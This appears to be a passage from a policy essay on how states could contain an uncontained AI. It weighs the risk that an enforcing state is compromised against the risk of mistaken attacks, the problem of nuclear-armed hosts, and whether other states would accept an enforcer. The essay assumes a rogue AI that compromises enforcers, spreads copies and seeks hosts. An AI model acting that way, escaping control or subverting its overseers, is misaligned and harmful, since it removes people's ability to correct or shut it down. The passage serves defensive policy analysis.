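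A compromised enforcer is much worse than one more ordinary host. Suppose that each of 200 parties has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a host, and that the enforcer, one of the 200, can stop 95 per cent of the other hosts. On average, that leaves about 0.5 hosts. If the AI takes over or paralyses the enforcer, about ten other hosts are free to supply the AI, and the enforcer itself becomes the largest host.

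Other states may have stopped preparing as well. In the earlier three-party example, an enforcer of strength 0.8 let the first two parties stop all effort. Without the enforcer, protection would fall to 0.2 if they had kept up their efforts, and to zero if they had stopped. The better the enforcer had seemed to work, the fewer investigators and fallback systems the others would probably have kept.

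Having several states able to act as enforcer would help, but it would also increase the risk of a mistaken attack. In the table, each enforcer has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and all of these events are independent.

| States able to act alone | Chance that all are compromised | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 5% |
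| 2 | 1 in 400 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |

If two enforcers had to agree before either could act, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 1 in 400. But there would be about a 10 per cent chance that the AI could block all action by compromising either of them. A joint American and Chinese enforcer would face this trade-off. One middle option is to let either side immediately cut off machines on its own territory, but require both to agree before either strikes anyone else.

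The figures in the table are also optimistic because they are based on enforcers failing independently. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the same AI had got into every enforcer's systems, perhaps because they all used the same supplier, no number of enforcers could bring the risk of total failure below 1 per cent. At least one enforcer should therefore use different software from the others and be able to operate without AI.

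### Could anyone compel a nuclear-armed host?

The record of nuclear enforcement suggests that states rarely attack a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even if an enforcer could stop every host without nuclear weapons, isolating the AI would still depend on all nine nuclear-armed states, including the enforcer, refusing to host it. If each has a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all nine refuse is 91 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to 63 per cent.

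Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder starts with covert measures partly to avoid a nuclear confrontation, but even those carry some risk of one. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear policy, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

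Superior AI might not solve this problem for the enforcer. Some analysts fear that it could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. But Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such detection methods even if a superintelligence used them.

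The case for a strike also depends on whether it would work. Suppose an uncontained AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war, and striking the host carries a 5 per cent risk of starting one. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of removing the threat, it is worth the risk only if the AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. If the AI probably has copies elsewhere, so that the strike has only a 4 per cent chance of removing the threat, it is not worth the risk even if the AI is otherwise certain to cause the catastrophe.

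An enforcer probably couldn't force a determined nuclear-armed host to comply, but it might persuade one. A government with nuclear weapons has a great deal to lose from an AI that might get into its command systems, and proof that the AI was out of control would probably persuade it more than a threat would. The enforcer could offer that proof, help search for the AI, and promise not to exploit any weakness the search revealed. If persuasion failed, other states could still limit the AI's access to money and networks outside the host's borders.

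### Would other states accept an enforcer?

States without advanced AI industries have particular reasons to object. Blomquist and colleagues argue that the gap between the countries that build the most advanced AI and those that mainly use it has already limited safety cooperation to a few decision-makers. Great powers might set and enforce standards that mostly serve themselves while they keep their technological lead. They also worry that restrictions on sharing technology will divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and that safety rules could make it harder to reduce poverty.

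Several of the proposals would give these countries good reason to complain. MIRI's draft treaty starts with a council of two members. Belfield's plan would withhold chips from countries whose regulation did not pass inspection, and poor countries might fail because they lacked regulators. In return, both would let members keep using AI under supervision. An enforcer could make the bargain fairer by paying for the regulators and giving smaller states a vote on when emergency powers end.

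Many governments are also trying to depend less on foreign AI. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) notes a widespread concern that the rise of this "sovereign AI" undermines international coordination. A country that builds its own data centres to escape American influence is unlikely to accept an American off-switch in them.

The strongest candidates have shown little interest in sharing the enforcer's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Rendall and colleagues record that President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in 2026, and they cite a New York Times report from that September in which he said that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, but as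 a forum without enforcement powers. The UN's new scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance can advise governments but not compel them.

Some analysts would rather reduce the need for an enforcer. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, without trying to restrict AI progress or win the race. Both papers mainly address conflict between states, but stronger defences would also limit damage from a rogue AI that nobody could remove.

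*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination. After an AI attack, governments might well give an enforcer powers they would have refused a month earlier. By then, however, the AI could have spread, and frightened governments might hand over those powers without limiting how long they lasted or who could use them.

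Agreeing on narrow permissions beforehand would be better, and there is a precedent. In 2004 Liberia, which has one of the world's largest shipping registers, agreed to let the United States board Liberian ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia does not answer a request within two hours, the United States may assume consent. A similar agreement on rogue AI could let a joint team isolate a suspected server if the host government did not respond in time, with compensation if the team was wrong. Many governments might sign because they would also want the AI gone, though a government that hoped to profit from hosting one would not.
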